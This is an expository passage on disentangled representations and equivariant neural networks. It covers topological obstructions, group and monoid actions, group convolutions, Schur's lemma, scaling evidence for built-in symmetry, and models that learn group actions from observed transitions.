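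Distances in the data can help choose among decompositions when algebra alone does not. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, by Pfau, Higgins and colleagues, shows that the factors can be found without labels if the true distances are known and each factor has nontrivial holonomy. Holonomy is the change in an arrow's direction after it is carried around a closed loop without being turned along the way. On a globe, an arrow carried from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round and back to the pole ends up pointing 90 degrees from its original direction. Rotations in three dimensions have nontrivial holonomy but a circle does not, so the result does not cover a continuous version of the grid world, whose factors are all circles.

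Three-dimensional rotations are also harder to mix with other changes because they do not all commute with one another. Combining "step to the right" with "next colour" gives a new factor because the combined move commutes with all colour steps. But combining "step to the right" with a quarter turn of the object gives a move that does not commute with turns about other axes, so it cannot belong to a factor separate from orientation. The definition therefore leaves the most choice of decomposition when changes commute, as shifts and changes of hue do, and such changes make up most of the standard examples.

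### Continuous codes and symmetric objects

Continuity doesn't constrain codes for a finite set of states, but it does when an object can turn through any angle. A continuous code that uses a single number must give the same value to some pair of different angles. If f(θ) is such a code and d(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°), then increasing θ by 180° reverses the sign of d. So d is zero somewhere in between, and there two opposite angles have the same code. The straight-line codes that CCI-VAE learned for a 12-step grid therefore have no exact continuous counterpart for a position that wraps around. Each such factor needs at least two dimensions, whether or not the action is linear. Keeping the factors separate also takes more dimensions, since two circles need four dimensions in separate subspaces but fit together in three as the surface of a doughnut.

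An encoder can have defects even when its latent space has the right shape. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes defects that can be present when the encoder's weights are randomly initialized. For example, an encoder from one circle to another may wrap the first around the second twice, or not at all. The number of wraps is a whole number, so small continuous changes to the encoder cannot alter it.

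Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, found that symmetric objects create a further obstruction. They consider codes in which one subspace holds all and only the information about a transformation, such as a shift, and another holds everything else. For example, a picture might consist of three pixels in a row, with shifts that wrap around. Most such pictures, like (1, 0, 0), have three distinct shifted versions. The position subspace must use the same three points for all of these pictures, since any difference would reveal which picture was shifted. But the black picture (0, 0, 0) stays the same when shifted, and an encoder cannot send one picture to three points. They prove more generally that no continuous encoder can achieve this separation for a finite group acting on the whole of a Euclidean space.

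Leaving out the symmetric pictures does not solve the problem, because an encoder also has to handle pictures close to them. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner has a tiny dot, the original and turned triangles differ only in the position of the dot. An encoder that records orientation on a circle of radius 1 must still put them 120 degrees apart, at a distance of about 1.73. As the dot shrinks, the pictures become nearly identical while their codes stay that far apart, so the encoder is discontinuous. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions and can only approximate such a jump.

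The triangle also violates the condition on merged states. A plain triangle looks the same at 0 degrees and at 120 degrees, so both orientations get the same code. If adding a dot counts as a change of shape, the two should still share a code after the dot is added, but an encoder that records orientation has to give them different codes.

The obstruction depends on requiring every shape to use the same circle. For three-pixel pictures, the Fourier transform gives a continuous code with the average brightness in one coordinate and the position in a plane. The black picture goes to the centre of the plane, where rotations leave it fixed, and nearly uniform pictures go near the centre. This code is equivariant to shifts, and each shift acts on it as a matrix. The distance from the centre depends on the picture's contrast, so the plane does not hold only position. A code can therefore be continuous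 and handle every picture if it does not completely separate a transformation from what it transforms.

Bouchacourt and colleagues' experiments fit their argument but do not isolate symmetry as the cause. When they trained variational autoencoders on rotated pictures of the digit 4, changing one coordinate of the code mostly rotated the digit. When they trained on all ten digits, rotation affected the whole code and was not confined to a low-dimensional subspace. They also trained a network that received the angle of every rotation and could represent rotation only in one plane. On 2,000 simple shapes, this network often produced a stereotypical shape that did not match the input. They acknowledge that a larger network with more training might do better.

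### Operators on the whole code

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose dropping the separate subspaces. In their definition, the group factorises into subgroups: every element is a product of one element from each subgroup, and any two subgroups share only the identity. Each subgroup has its own operators, called distributed operators, which may act on the entire code, and the encoder must be equivariant. Because the subgroups need not commute, the definition covers combinations of shifts and rotations, which the definition of Higgins and colleagues cannot separate.

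Their main example is the shift operator. For a transformation that returns to its start after K steps, it divides the code into blocks of K numbers and cyclically shifts each block by one place per step. Group representations explain why this suits pictures. If a shift moves the N pixels of a picture in cycles of length K, each of the K frequencies occurs N/K times. The shift operator also contains each of these frequencies equally often, whereas an operator that rotates one plane and leaves everything else fixed does not. An invertible linear encoder cannot change how often each frequency occurs, so it can match the pixels to the shift operator but generally not to the single rotating plane. In the experiments, a linear autoencoder learned rotations of simple shapes with the shift operator but failed with the single plane. The researchers also handled five horizontal shifts, five vertical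 shifts and four rotations together by applying several shift operators in sequence, with linear layers in between.

However, the new definition admits many more codes. Raw pixels satisfy it, since shifting a picture permutes its pixels and each permutation is a matrix on the whole picture. More generally, dropping the subspaces brings back the problem that one-to-one encoders inherit their action. Beyond equivariance, the definition requires the model to include an explicit operator for each kind of change. This is useful to someone who wants to rotate an object by editing its code, but the requirement does little to constrain how the code is organised.

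### Changes that cannot be undone

Many changes do not form a group. Facebook AI's *Building AI that can understand variation in the world around us* (2021) gives the example of turning an object in front of an uneven background, where there are many ways to fill in the pixels that come into view. Other changes are irreversible in the world itself, or are possible only in some states. For example, an agent may be able to open a door only when standing next to it.

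Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, replace the group with whatever algebra an agent's actions have. They model the world as a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. Two arrows from the same state must have different labels, and an action with no arrow from a state is undefined there. Two sequences of actions count as the same if they lead to the same outcome from every state. In a 2 × 2 grid that wraps around, for example, up has the same effect as down and left the same as right. This leaves the four-element group of flips from the coloured shapes. In other worlds the result is not a group, and Dean and colleagues show that the original definition then misses part of the structure.

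Burning a candle is a simple example of an action that cannot be undone. Suppose the candle is tall, short or burnt out, and the only action is to burn it for an hour. A tall candle becomes short, a short one burns out, and a burnt-out one stays as it is. Burning for two hours has the same effect as burning for three. The actions compose and include doing nothing, but burning has no inverse, so they form a monoid and not a group. The condition on merged states still applies, because deriving it did not require inverses. A code may merge short with burnt out, since both are burnt out an hour later, but it may not merge only tall with short, since an hour later they are short and burnt out, which that code keeps separate. The permitted code has one class of two states and another of one, whereas merged classes on the clock had to be equal in size.

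The theory of irreducible blocks does not carry over so easily to irreversible changes. A one-hot code for the candle has coordinate vectors e₁ for tall, e₂ for short and e₃ for burnt out. Burning takes e₁ − e₂ to e₂ − e₃, and e₂ − e₃ to zero. In the plane spanned by these two vectors, the line through e₂ − e₃ is the only one that burning maps into itself, so the plane does not split into smaller blocks. If a finite group acted on the plane and preserved one line, it would also preserve a second, and the plane would split. A definition that sorts irreducible blocks by which factor acts on them therefore needs more care when changes are irreversible.

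Separating the parts of the code still makes sense, and Dean and colleagues generalise both equivariance and disentangling to arbitrary algebras. They use category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them only through how the arrows compose, to show that each independent part of the algebra can have its own equivariance condition. For example, in a code for a clock next to a candle, a group could act on one part and a monoid on another.

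Zhang and Sugiyama describe the same ideas in the standard terms of category theory. A group or monoid is a category with a single object, whose arrows are the transformations. An action is a functor, which turns each abstract arrow into an actual map while preserving composition, and an equivariant encoder is a natural transformation between two functors. The definition of Higgins and colleagues is a special case in which the functors preserve products. This formulation shows which of the definition's assumptions are specific to groups, but does not remove the earlier objection, since a one-to-one encoder carries over the action of a monoid to the representation as easily as that of a group.

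The categorical version also covers operations with more than one input. If an operation c combines two inputs, the corresponding requirement is

f(c(x₁, x₂)) = c(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where the c on the right is an operation on codes. Addition is such an operation: a network meets the requirement if it can combine the codes of two numbers into the code of their sum.

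## Networks with the symmetry built into their layers

A designer who knows which transformations matter can choose how they act on the latent space before training, then allow only layers that commute with that action. Convolutional networks work this way for shifts of an image. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended the method to rotations and reflections, and researchers have since built similar networks for molecules and robots.

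### One filter under four quarter-turns

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across a picture. At each position x it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results:

[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x),

where f(y) is the brightness of pixel y and ψ is the filter. Shifting the picture shifts the output, because every position uses the same weights. Turning the picture does not simply turn the output. It has the same effect as turning the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original picture and then turning the output. A layer that applies all four quarter-turned copies of a filter therefore already computes every number that it would need for a turned picture.

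Cohen and Welling obtain such a layer by replacing the shift in the formula with a general transformation g:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

Here g can be any combination of whole-pixel shifts and quarter-turns. These combinations form a group called p4. Researchers call this first layer a lifting layer because its input has one number per pixel and its output has one number per group element, which means four per pixel.

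For example, a filter might have weight 2 on the pixel to the right, weight 1 on the pixel above and zeros elsewhere. Suppose it is applied at a pixel whose right neighbour has brightness 3 and upper neighbour has brightness 1, with dark neighbours to the left and below. A quarter turn of the picture anticlockwise about that pixel puts the 3 above it and the 1 to its left.

| Filter turned by | Weights | Response to the original | Response to the turned picture |
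|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 right, 1 above | 7 | 3 |
| 90° | 2 above, 1 left | 2 | 7 |
| 180° | 2 left, 1 below | 0 | 2 |
| 270° | 2 below, 1 right | 3 | 0 |

The turn changes the list (7, 2, 0, 3) to (3, 7, 2, 0), moving each number one place along and the last to the front. An ordinary layer computes only the first row, so it gives 7 before the turn and 3 after it. The 7 does not determine the 3, because a pixel with brightness 2 on its right and 3 above it also gives 7 before the turn but gives 2 after it.

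### Convolution over the group

The second layer receives a function on the group, so its filters must also be functions on the group:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), with h running over the whole group.

Such a filter can respond to a horizontal edge just below a vertical one, and its rotated copies respond to the same arrangement in the other three orientations.

To prove that this layer is equivariant, write L_u f for the feature map f after transformation by u, so that (L_u f)(h) = f(u⁻¹h). Then

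[(L_u f) ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h)
= Σ_k f(k) ψ(g⁻¹uk)
= Σ_k f(k) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k)
= [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g)
= [L_u(f ⋆ ψ)](g).

The second line substitutes h = uk, which is valid because uk takes each value in the group exactly once as k ranges over the group. The proof works for any weights.

The other operations in a network may or may not preserve equivariance. Replacing negative numbers with zero preserves it, because the transformations only move numbers around. Taking the largest of the four responses at each pixel gives a map that turns like an ordinary picture. But keeping only every second pixel preserves equivariance just for shifts by an even number of pixels, and only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees map a square grid of pixels onto itself. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports violations even in networks designed for equivariance, and attributes them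 mainly to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a signal has finer detail than the grid can hold.

### Steerable features and Schur's lemma

One response per orientation becomes expensive for small angles and impossible for continuous rotation. Steerable features avoid this. A feature is steerable if a known matrix turns its old value into its new one whenever the input is transformed. The four responses above contain several such features:

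- Their sum, 12, stays the same after the turn.
- Their alternating sum, 7 − 2 + 0 − 3 = 2, becomes −2.
- The differences between opposite responses, (7 − 0, 2 − 3) = (7, −1), become (1, 7), which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees.

A network can directly store blocks that are irreducible representations of the quarter-turns over the real numbers, with as many copies of each as its designer chooses. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (Cohen, Geiger and Weiler, 2018) describes each feature map as a field, like a map of wind directions. Turning a wind map moves each arrow to a new place and rotates it.

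Schur's lemma determines how a linear layer can combine these blocks. Suppose that a linear map T takes one irreducible block to another and commutes with the group, so that Tρ₁(g) = ρ₂(g)T. If Tv = 0, then

Tρ₁(g)v = ρ₂(g)Tv = 0.

The vectors that T sends to zero therefore form a subspace that the group preserves. An irreducible block has only two such subspaces, the zero vector alone and the whole block. The same reasoning applies to the outputs of T, so T is either zero or invertible. If it is invertible, the two blocks are the same irreducible representation, up to a change of coordinates.

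If both blocks have the same coordinates and we use complex numbers, T has some eigenvalue λ, meaning that it multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. The map T − λI also commutes with the group and sends that vector to zero. It is therefore not invertible and must be zero, so T = λI.

A linear equivariant layer can therefore only form weighted sums of copies of the same irreducible representation. A layer that maps three vectors in space to two has 6 free weights instead of 54. A layer that maps the four quarter-turn responses to another four has 4 free weights instead of 16, with one for the sum, one for the alternating sum and two for the plane. The plane has two weights because rotations of a plane commute with one another, so over the real numbers the layer can rotate the plane as well as scale it.

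*Fundamental Limits of Transferability and Equivariance in Algebraic Signal Models I* (Parada-Mayorga, 2026) proves a similar result for linear maps between two domains, such as a graph and a smaller sample of it. A map that commutes with filtering splits into blocks, one for each group of matching eigenvalues, and is unconstrained within each block. The zero map always commutes with filtering but, like a constant encoder, keeps no information about its input.

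Different kinds of block can interact only through non-linear steps, and some of these break the symmetry. For example, replacing negative coordinates with zero turns the vector (−1, 0) into (0, 0). Rotating the vector by 180 degrees first gives (1, 0), which the replacement leaves unchanged. No rotation takes (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the replacement is not equivariant to rotation. Cohen and colleagues list safer choices, such as functions of a vector's length, tensor products, and gates that multiply a vector by an invariant number.

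### Why linear equivariant layers are convolutions

A linear layer from the twelve hours of a clock to another twelve numbers is a 12 × 12 matrix K. If it is equivariant, moving both the input and the output by a hours cannot change the weight between them:

K(x + a, y + a) = K(x, y).

The weight then depends only on the difference y − x, so 12 of the 144 weights are free, and the layer is a convolution that wraps around.

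Cohen and colleagues prove the general version for homogeneous spaces, which are spaces where some group element takes any point to any other. The plane with its shifts is one example and the sphere with its rotations is another. They write a linear map as an integral with a weight κ(g, g′) for each pair of group elements. Equivariance requires

κ(ug, ug′) = κ(g, g′) for every u.

Choosing u = g⁻¹ shows that the weight depends only on g⁻¹g′, as in a group convolution. Every linear equivariant map between such feature spaces is therefore a convolution, under mild technical conditions on the group. Cohen and colleagues credit George Mackey with essentially the same results around 1950.

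Transformations that leave a point fixed also constrain the weights. Rotations about the Earth's axis leave the North Pole where it is, so a filter centred there that turns one invariant quantity into another must have constant weights along each circle of latitude. Similarly, if a layer equivariant to quarter-turns maps a picture to a picture with one number per pixel, its filter must be unchanged by a quarter-turn. The lifting layer gives each pixel four numbers, so its filter does not need this symmetry.

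The theorem does not cover every network. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) derives the same general form and notes that extending it to arbitrary graphs and meshes requires dropping the assumption of a homogeneous space. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) restates the theorem for linear layers as part of a study of non-linear ones.

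### Rotated digits

Cohen and Welling tested their design on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits, using 10,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the design and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. They replaced each layer with a p4 convolution and halved the number of filters, which kept the number of weights about the same. The error fell to 2.28%, below the previous record of 3.98%. A version that discarded orientation after every layer had an error of 3.21%, which supports their argument that a network needs to retain information about how the parts of a digit are turned relative to one another. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports reproducing the results.

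The original comparison lacked an important control, an ordinary network trained on rotated copies of its examples. This training method, called data augmentation, can also teach a network about rotation. *Learning Invariant Representations for Equivariant Neural Networks Using Orthogonal Moments* (2022) lists an error of 3.50% for the ordinary network with augmentation, which closes slightly more than half of the gap.

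Cohen and Welling also reduced the error of a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 9.45% to 6.46% by building in reflections and quarter-turns. When the training data were augmented with flips and small shifts, building in these symmetries reduced the error from 5.61% to 4.94%. Most objects in these photographs are upright, so the lower error doesn't show that the data have the built-in symmetry.

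The choice of group can still matter. The preprint *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compares an equivariant network with three others: one without constraints, one that training only encourages to be equivariant, and one built for the wrong group. The network built for the correct group had the shallowest slope as task difficulty increased, and the 95% intervals for the difference in slope between it and each of the others excluded zero. This counts against the idea that any restriction on the weights would have helped equally.

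### AlphaFold 3 and tests at larger scale

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had equivariance built into its architecture, but AlphaFold 3 dropped this constraint. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), several later models of molecules and materials have done the same, because augmentation gave similar performance with simpler code and less computation. This is evidence that state-of-the-art systems can do without built-in equivariance, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of equivariance itself, since AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways.

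Defenders of equivariance reply that equivariant models make better use of limited data. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A model had to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. The task is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene. Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with an equivariant transformer chosen to resemble it as closely as possible.

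One series of experiments fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant model did better than the ordinary model throughout, and its lead was largest when data were scarce. However, augmentation made the ordinary model equally data-efficient when training repeated the examples thousands of times. Augmentation can therefore largely match the data efficiency of built-in equivariance if there is enough computation for many passes through the data.

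In another series, data were practically unlimited and computation ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The error fell with computation C approximately as C^−0.268 for the ordinary model and C^−0.236 for the equivariant one. The confidence intervals for these exponents overlap, so the results don't show that either model improves faster. But the equivariant model's error was about half as large at every level of computation. By the fitted law, the ordinary model would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

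That advantage is measured in theoretical operations. Brehmer and colleagues note that two models with the same operation count could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time, and that their equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. They also studied only one task and two kinds of model, using about a millionth of the compute of the largest language models of the time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. Here the exponents differ clearly:

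| Network | Geometric features | Exponent | Error remaining after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | unconstrained | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | invariant numbers and vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | higher irreducible representations of rotations | 0.40 | 40% |

If these trends continue, the gap between the first and last rows will widen as computation grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering when they measured training time instead of operations. They also tried substitutes for built-in equivariance. Penalising the unconstrained network for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule multiplied the computation by six and left the exponent unchanged. Augmentation prevented overfitting when they trained for 100 passes on 1% of the data, but eSEN's lead still grew.

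The exponents reflect more than the effect of symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. The exponent of EGNN, the simplest, is much closer to that of the unconstrained network than to that of eSEN. The networks also differ in how many atoms each message takes into account and in how much they gain from extra layers. The results support richer geometric features at least as much as they support equivariance. Within eSEN, raising the highest order of irreducible representation from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent.

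More recent work has not settled the matter. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) predicts quantities such as molecular spectra without built-in equivariance. It notes that a single model may deviate too far from equivariance for some uses, and reduces the deviation by averaging several independently trained models. In robotics, *EquiVLA* (2026) adds rotational structure to a pretrained robot controller, raising its success rate from 78.1% to 92.6% on simulated tasks and from 54% to 72% on five real-robot tasks. EquiVLA is only approximately equivariant, because it keeps an ordinary vision network and averages its outputs over eight rotated copies of each image. Some of the gain may come from this extra processing.

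### Orientations missing from the training data

Built-in equivariance offers a guarantee for orientations that never appear in training. Suppose that an encoder E and a predictor F are both equivariant and that ρ(g) is a rotation matrix. For a state s with next state s′, the prediction error after turning the whole scene is

‖F(g·s) − E(g·s′)‖ = ‖ρ(g)(F(s) − E(s′))‖ = ‖F(s) − E(s′)‖,

because rotations preserve length. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, checked this in laptop-scale experiments in which training covered only a limited range of orientations. The equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation. A larger ordinary model's error grew by a median factor of 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three when it moved outside the training range. With augmentation over all rotations, the factor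 fell to between 1.06 and 1.46.

A constant error can still be large. In Wang's three-dimensional test, the equivariant model's squared error was 43% of the error from predicting no change. A companion preprint, *Certified World Models* (2026), reports that an ordinary model 56 times larger was more accurate on the orientations that training covered but at least 10 times worse on the others.

Equivariant models also did better in other small preprints, by varying margins. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), augmented networks remained less accurate than equivariant ones. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares models with the same number of weights, about 5,000, and finds that the equivariant one has 3–4% less error. That model was only 6–7% better than copying its input, so the test gives little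 evidence about harder problems.

### Equivariance before training

A group-convolutional network is provably equivariant for any weights, even random ones. Wang explains that this is why no training algorithm could break the symmetry, and measured deviations of about one part in a million after training. Finding a group action in such a network's latent space therefore confirms that the code is correct. Only measurements on ordinary networks can show whether they acquire equivariance during training.

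Built-in equivariance also does not separate the factors of the group. On a 12 × 12 grid that wraps around at the edges, a convolutional layer is exactly equivariant to both horizontal and vertical shifts. But an output that is bright at one position and dark elsewhere is a one-hot code, which mixes rows with columns just as the one-hot code for coloured shapes mixed shape with colour. Only 23 of the 144 irreducible representations in this code are allowed under the linear definition of Higgins and colleagues.

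In Wang's models, the latent space consists entirely of copies of the ordinary rotation matrix, so rotating the scene changes every part of it, leaving no part for properties that rotation does not change, such as colour. A designer can add invariant numbers to represent these properties. For example, EquiVLA's output keeps the width of the robot's gripper separate from the horizontal position of its hand, because its designers specified in advance which numbers rotate with the scene and which stay fixed.

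## Learning the group action from observed changes

The designer of an equivariant network supplies the group action, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn it by acting, comparing its observations before and after, and inferring how its representation should change. Since 2019, researchers have trained models to do this with varying amounts of help.

### What still images leave open

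Unlabelled pictures alone do not determine which quantities are the factors. Locatello and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, for factors that vary continuously and independently. Take two such factors, for example an object's size and brightness. The proof constructs two new quantities that have the same joint statistics, although each depends on both size and brightness:

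1. Replace each factor with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that all values are equally likely.
2. Stretch the ranks so that each factor follows a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the pair of values by 45 degrees.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The rotation leaves the statistics unchanged because the joint distribution of two independent standard bell curves is the same in every direction. The rotation is also the only step that mixes the factors. A decoder that unmixes the new quantities before drawing will produce the same pictures as the original decoder, each just as often. Someone who sees only the pictures therefore has no reason to prefer size and brightness to the mixtures without further assumptions about the world. Other angles give infinitely many alternatives, and the same construction works with more than two factors.

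Even if we know the factors, still images may not show how they change. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, consider an agent whose colour cycles through red, green and blue in one world, and through red, blue and green in another. Both worlds have the same states and group, and they can produce the same images. But "next colour" turns red into green in the first world and into blue in the second, so a latent action that is right for one is wrong for the other. Telling the worlds apart requires transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation.

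Their general proof reorders the states of each factor in the same way. It counts N! orders for a factor with N states, but some of these describe the same cycle, such as "red, green, blue" and "green, blue, red". There are only (N − 1)! distinct cycles, so three hues give two worlds rather than six. The argument still holds, because twelve columns give 39,916,800 worlds. However, it shows only that still pictures cannot determine the latent action. A one-to-one encoder can be equivariant in each of these worlds, with a different latent action in each.

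Real pictures often contain clues about the order of states, because neighbouring states look alike. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (*Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, 2020) tested how much this matters with a ball on a 10 × 10 grid that wraps around. As on the earlier grid, CCI-VAE placed neighbouring positions side by side but lost the wrap-around. They then replaced each picture with a one-hot vector, so that every pair of positions was equally dissimilar. CCI-VAE and another autoencoder trained on single observations found no structure, whereas a model trained on transitions still arranged the codes on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

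### One matrix per action

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues studied a disc that moves left, right, up or down on a plane that wraps around. They first trained a version of CCI-VAE on still images, which gave two coordinates for the disc's position. A second network then learned from transitions how each move changes these coordinates, including the jump when the disc wraps around an edge. This second step produced a non-linear group action without changing the learned coordinates.

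To learn a linear action, they trained the codes and the action together in a model called Forward-VAE. Its codes have four numbers, two for each direction of movement, and each action has its own 4 × 4 matrix. In the matrices for left and right, the only trainable entries form a 2 × 2 block that acts on one pair of numbers. The rest of the matrix leaves the other pair unchanged. The matrices for up and down have the opposite arrangement. If zₜ is the code before action aₜ and zₜ₊₁ is the code after it, the loss is

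L = L_reconstruction + γ L_KL + ‖A(aₜ)zₜ − zₜ₊₁‖².

The reconstruction term compares each decoded picture with the original. The KL term, whose weight γ falls during training, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The last term measures how well the action's matrix predicts the next code. An encoder that sent every picture to zero would minimize this last term, but it could not reconstruct the pictures.

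After training on 15,000 transitions, the blocks were close to rotations by 60 degrees, with a mean squared difference of about 10⁻⁴ from exact rotations. This surprised Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, since the loss does not explicitly require rotations. The result follows partly from algebra, because any 2 × 2 matrix that cycles through exactly six codes is such a rotation, up to a change of coordinates.

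Small errors still build up over repeated applications of the matrices. An exact rotation has determinant 1, so it preserves area. If a learned block had determinant 0.99, then 100 steps would shrink areas to 37% of their original size. In the experiment, the determinant of the composed matrices did collapse towards zero.

Disentanglement also required the zeros that the designers put in the matrices. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made every entry trainable, the model still learned from transitions a linear action that described the movements correctly, but its codes mixed horizontal with vertical position.

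Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested whether these codes help identify the action that links two successive codes. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible classifier achieved perfect accuracy with every kind of code. The linear disentangled codes worked best with a restricted classifier, and the non-linear ones worked best with little data, but they describe the advantage as small.

### Composing planar rotations

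Quessard and colleagues did not tell their model which numbers each action should change. They required only that each action be a rotation of the latent space, which they built from rotations in single planes:

g = R₁₂(θ₁₂) R₁₃(θ₁₃) … Rₙ₋₁,ₙ(θₙ₋₁,ₙ),

where Rᵢⱼ(θ) rotates the plane of coordinates i and j by the angle θ. Four coordinates have six such planes, so each action has six trainable angles. Products of rotations always have determinant 1, so repeated steps cannot make the codes shrink as they did in Forward-VAE.

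During training, the model encodes one picture, applies the matrices for the next five actions in turn, and decodes the result after each step. The loss compares these decoded pictures with the ones that the agent actually saw:

L_rec = Σₖ loss(d(gₖ … g₂g₁ f(o₀)), oₖ),

where f is the encoder and d is the decoder. To separate the factors, Quessard and colleagues add a penalty on actions that use more than one plane. For each action, they leave out the largest angle and add up the squares of the others. An action with angles of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 radians, and zeros elsewhere, has a penalty of 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. A rotation in a single plane has no penalty, however large its angle.

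For the ball on the 10 × 10 grid, the model trained with the penalty represented vertical moves as 36-degree rotations in one plane and horizontal moves as 36-degree rotations in another. Its total penalty was 0.00012. A model trained without the penalty also learned the torus, but its actions mixed the coordinates, and the same measure was 0.32. When the latent space had more than four dimensions, the model did not use the extra ones.

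They also tried a teapot in front of a coloured background. Six actions turned the scene by 72 degrees in either direction about three axes, and two stepped forwards or backwards through five colours. From a single sequence of 1,000 random actions, the model learned to use three dimensions for the turns and two more for the colours. This is the separation that the definition of Higgins and colleagues allows. In another experiment, a ball on a sphere could rotate around it by any angle about three axes, and a small network learned to convert each axis and angle into a rotation matrix.

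The penalty favours a decomposition that suits the available actions, which may differ from the one a person would choose. Suppose an agent can change an object's colour or make the combined move from the grid world, one column right and one colour forward. The code that stores colour minus column has no penalty, because each action rotates a single plane, whereas the code with separate circles for column and colour is penalised for the combined move. In the experiments, each action changed only one of the intended factors.

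Disentangling also improved predictions over long sequences. On a 5 × 5 grid, Quessard and colleagues compared their model with a network that encoded and decoded a new picture at every step. The network's errors grew rapidly as the sequence lengthened. The model with rotation matrices made smaller errors, and adding the penalty reduced them further. Quessard and colleagues attribute the improvement to matrices that more accurately preserve properties of the world, such as its wrap-around.

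The related *Homomorphism Autoencoder* of Keurti and colleagues (2023) does not assume a particular group or limit the agent to a fixed list of actions. A network converts each action g into a matrix ρ(g), and the loss compares predicted codes and decoded pictures with the real ones over several steps. If the predictions were exact and the codes spanned the latent space, ρ would be a homomorphism, by Sun's argument that an exact action on the codes must compose. In practice the predictions are approximate, and training on several steps penalises errors that accumulate.

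### A score for linear disentanglement

It is hard to compare these methods by looking at plots of their codes. Tonnaer and colleagues therefore use a score that, like the error measure of Pérez Rey and colleagues, undoes each transformation in the latent space and measures how far the resulting points scatter. If each picture xₙ is the result of applying a known transformation gₙ to one base picture, h is the encoder and M is the mean of the points, the score is

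D = (1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹h(xₙ) − M‖².

Lower values are better, and zero is perfect. The full definition takes the lowest value over all allowed ρ and uses a measure of length that depends on the encoder and the data.

For a factor that wraps around, the practical procedure has three steps. It subtracts the average code over that factor's positions, finds the plane in which the remaining codes vary most, and tries rotations at whole-number frequencies from −10 to 10. It then averages the best scores for the different factors. Consider a dial with four positions, 0 to 3:

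| Code | Spread around the mean | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Four points around a circle of radius 1, in order | 1 | 0 |
| The same points, with positions 1 and 2 swapped | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

For the last row, subtracting the mean gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Undoing turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees moves these values to (−1.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Their mean is (−0.5, 0.5), and their average squared distance from it is 0.75. No other frequency gives a lower value. The first two codes use the same four points, but their scores differ because the score depends on which position each point represents. A constant code would score 0 with this formula, so the score is meaningful only if the codes vary.

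Tonnaer and colleagues also used the score to train a model, LSBD-VAE. They give each cyclic factor its own circle in the latent space and specify how the group rotates it. The model learns from unlabelled pictures, as an ordinary autoencoder would, and from a smaller set of pictures related by known transformations. For this smaller set, the loss includes the scatter in the formula above, with the mean moved onto the circle. The decoder receives this mean, rotated to the right position for each picture, instead of the original codes.

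They tested the model on pictures of a square, an arrow and an aeroplane, each with two factors of 64 positions, and on two collections of rotated objects. It scored very well on all of them. On the first three data sets, a few labelled pairs of pictures were enough, as were 50 sequences of 100 steps. The small number of labels needed is more informative than the scores, which are partly a result of the training setup, since the loss includes a version of the score and the designers supplied the correct group.

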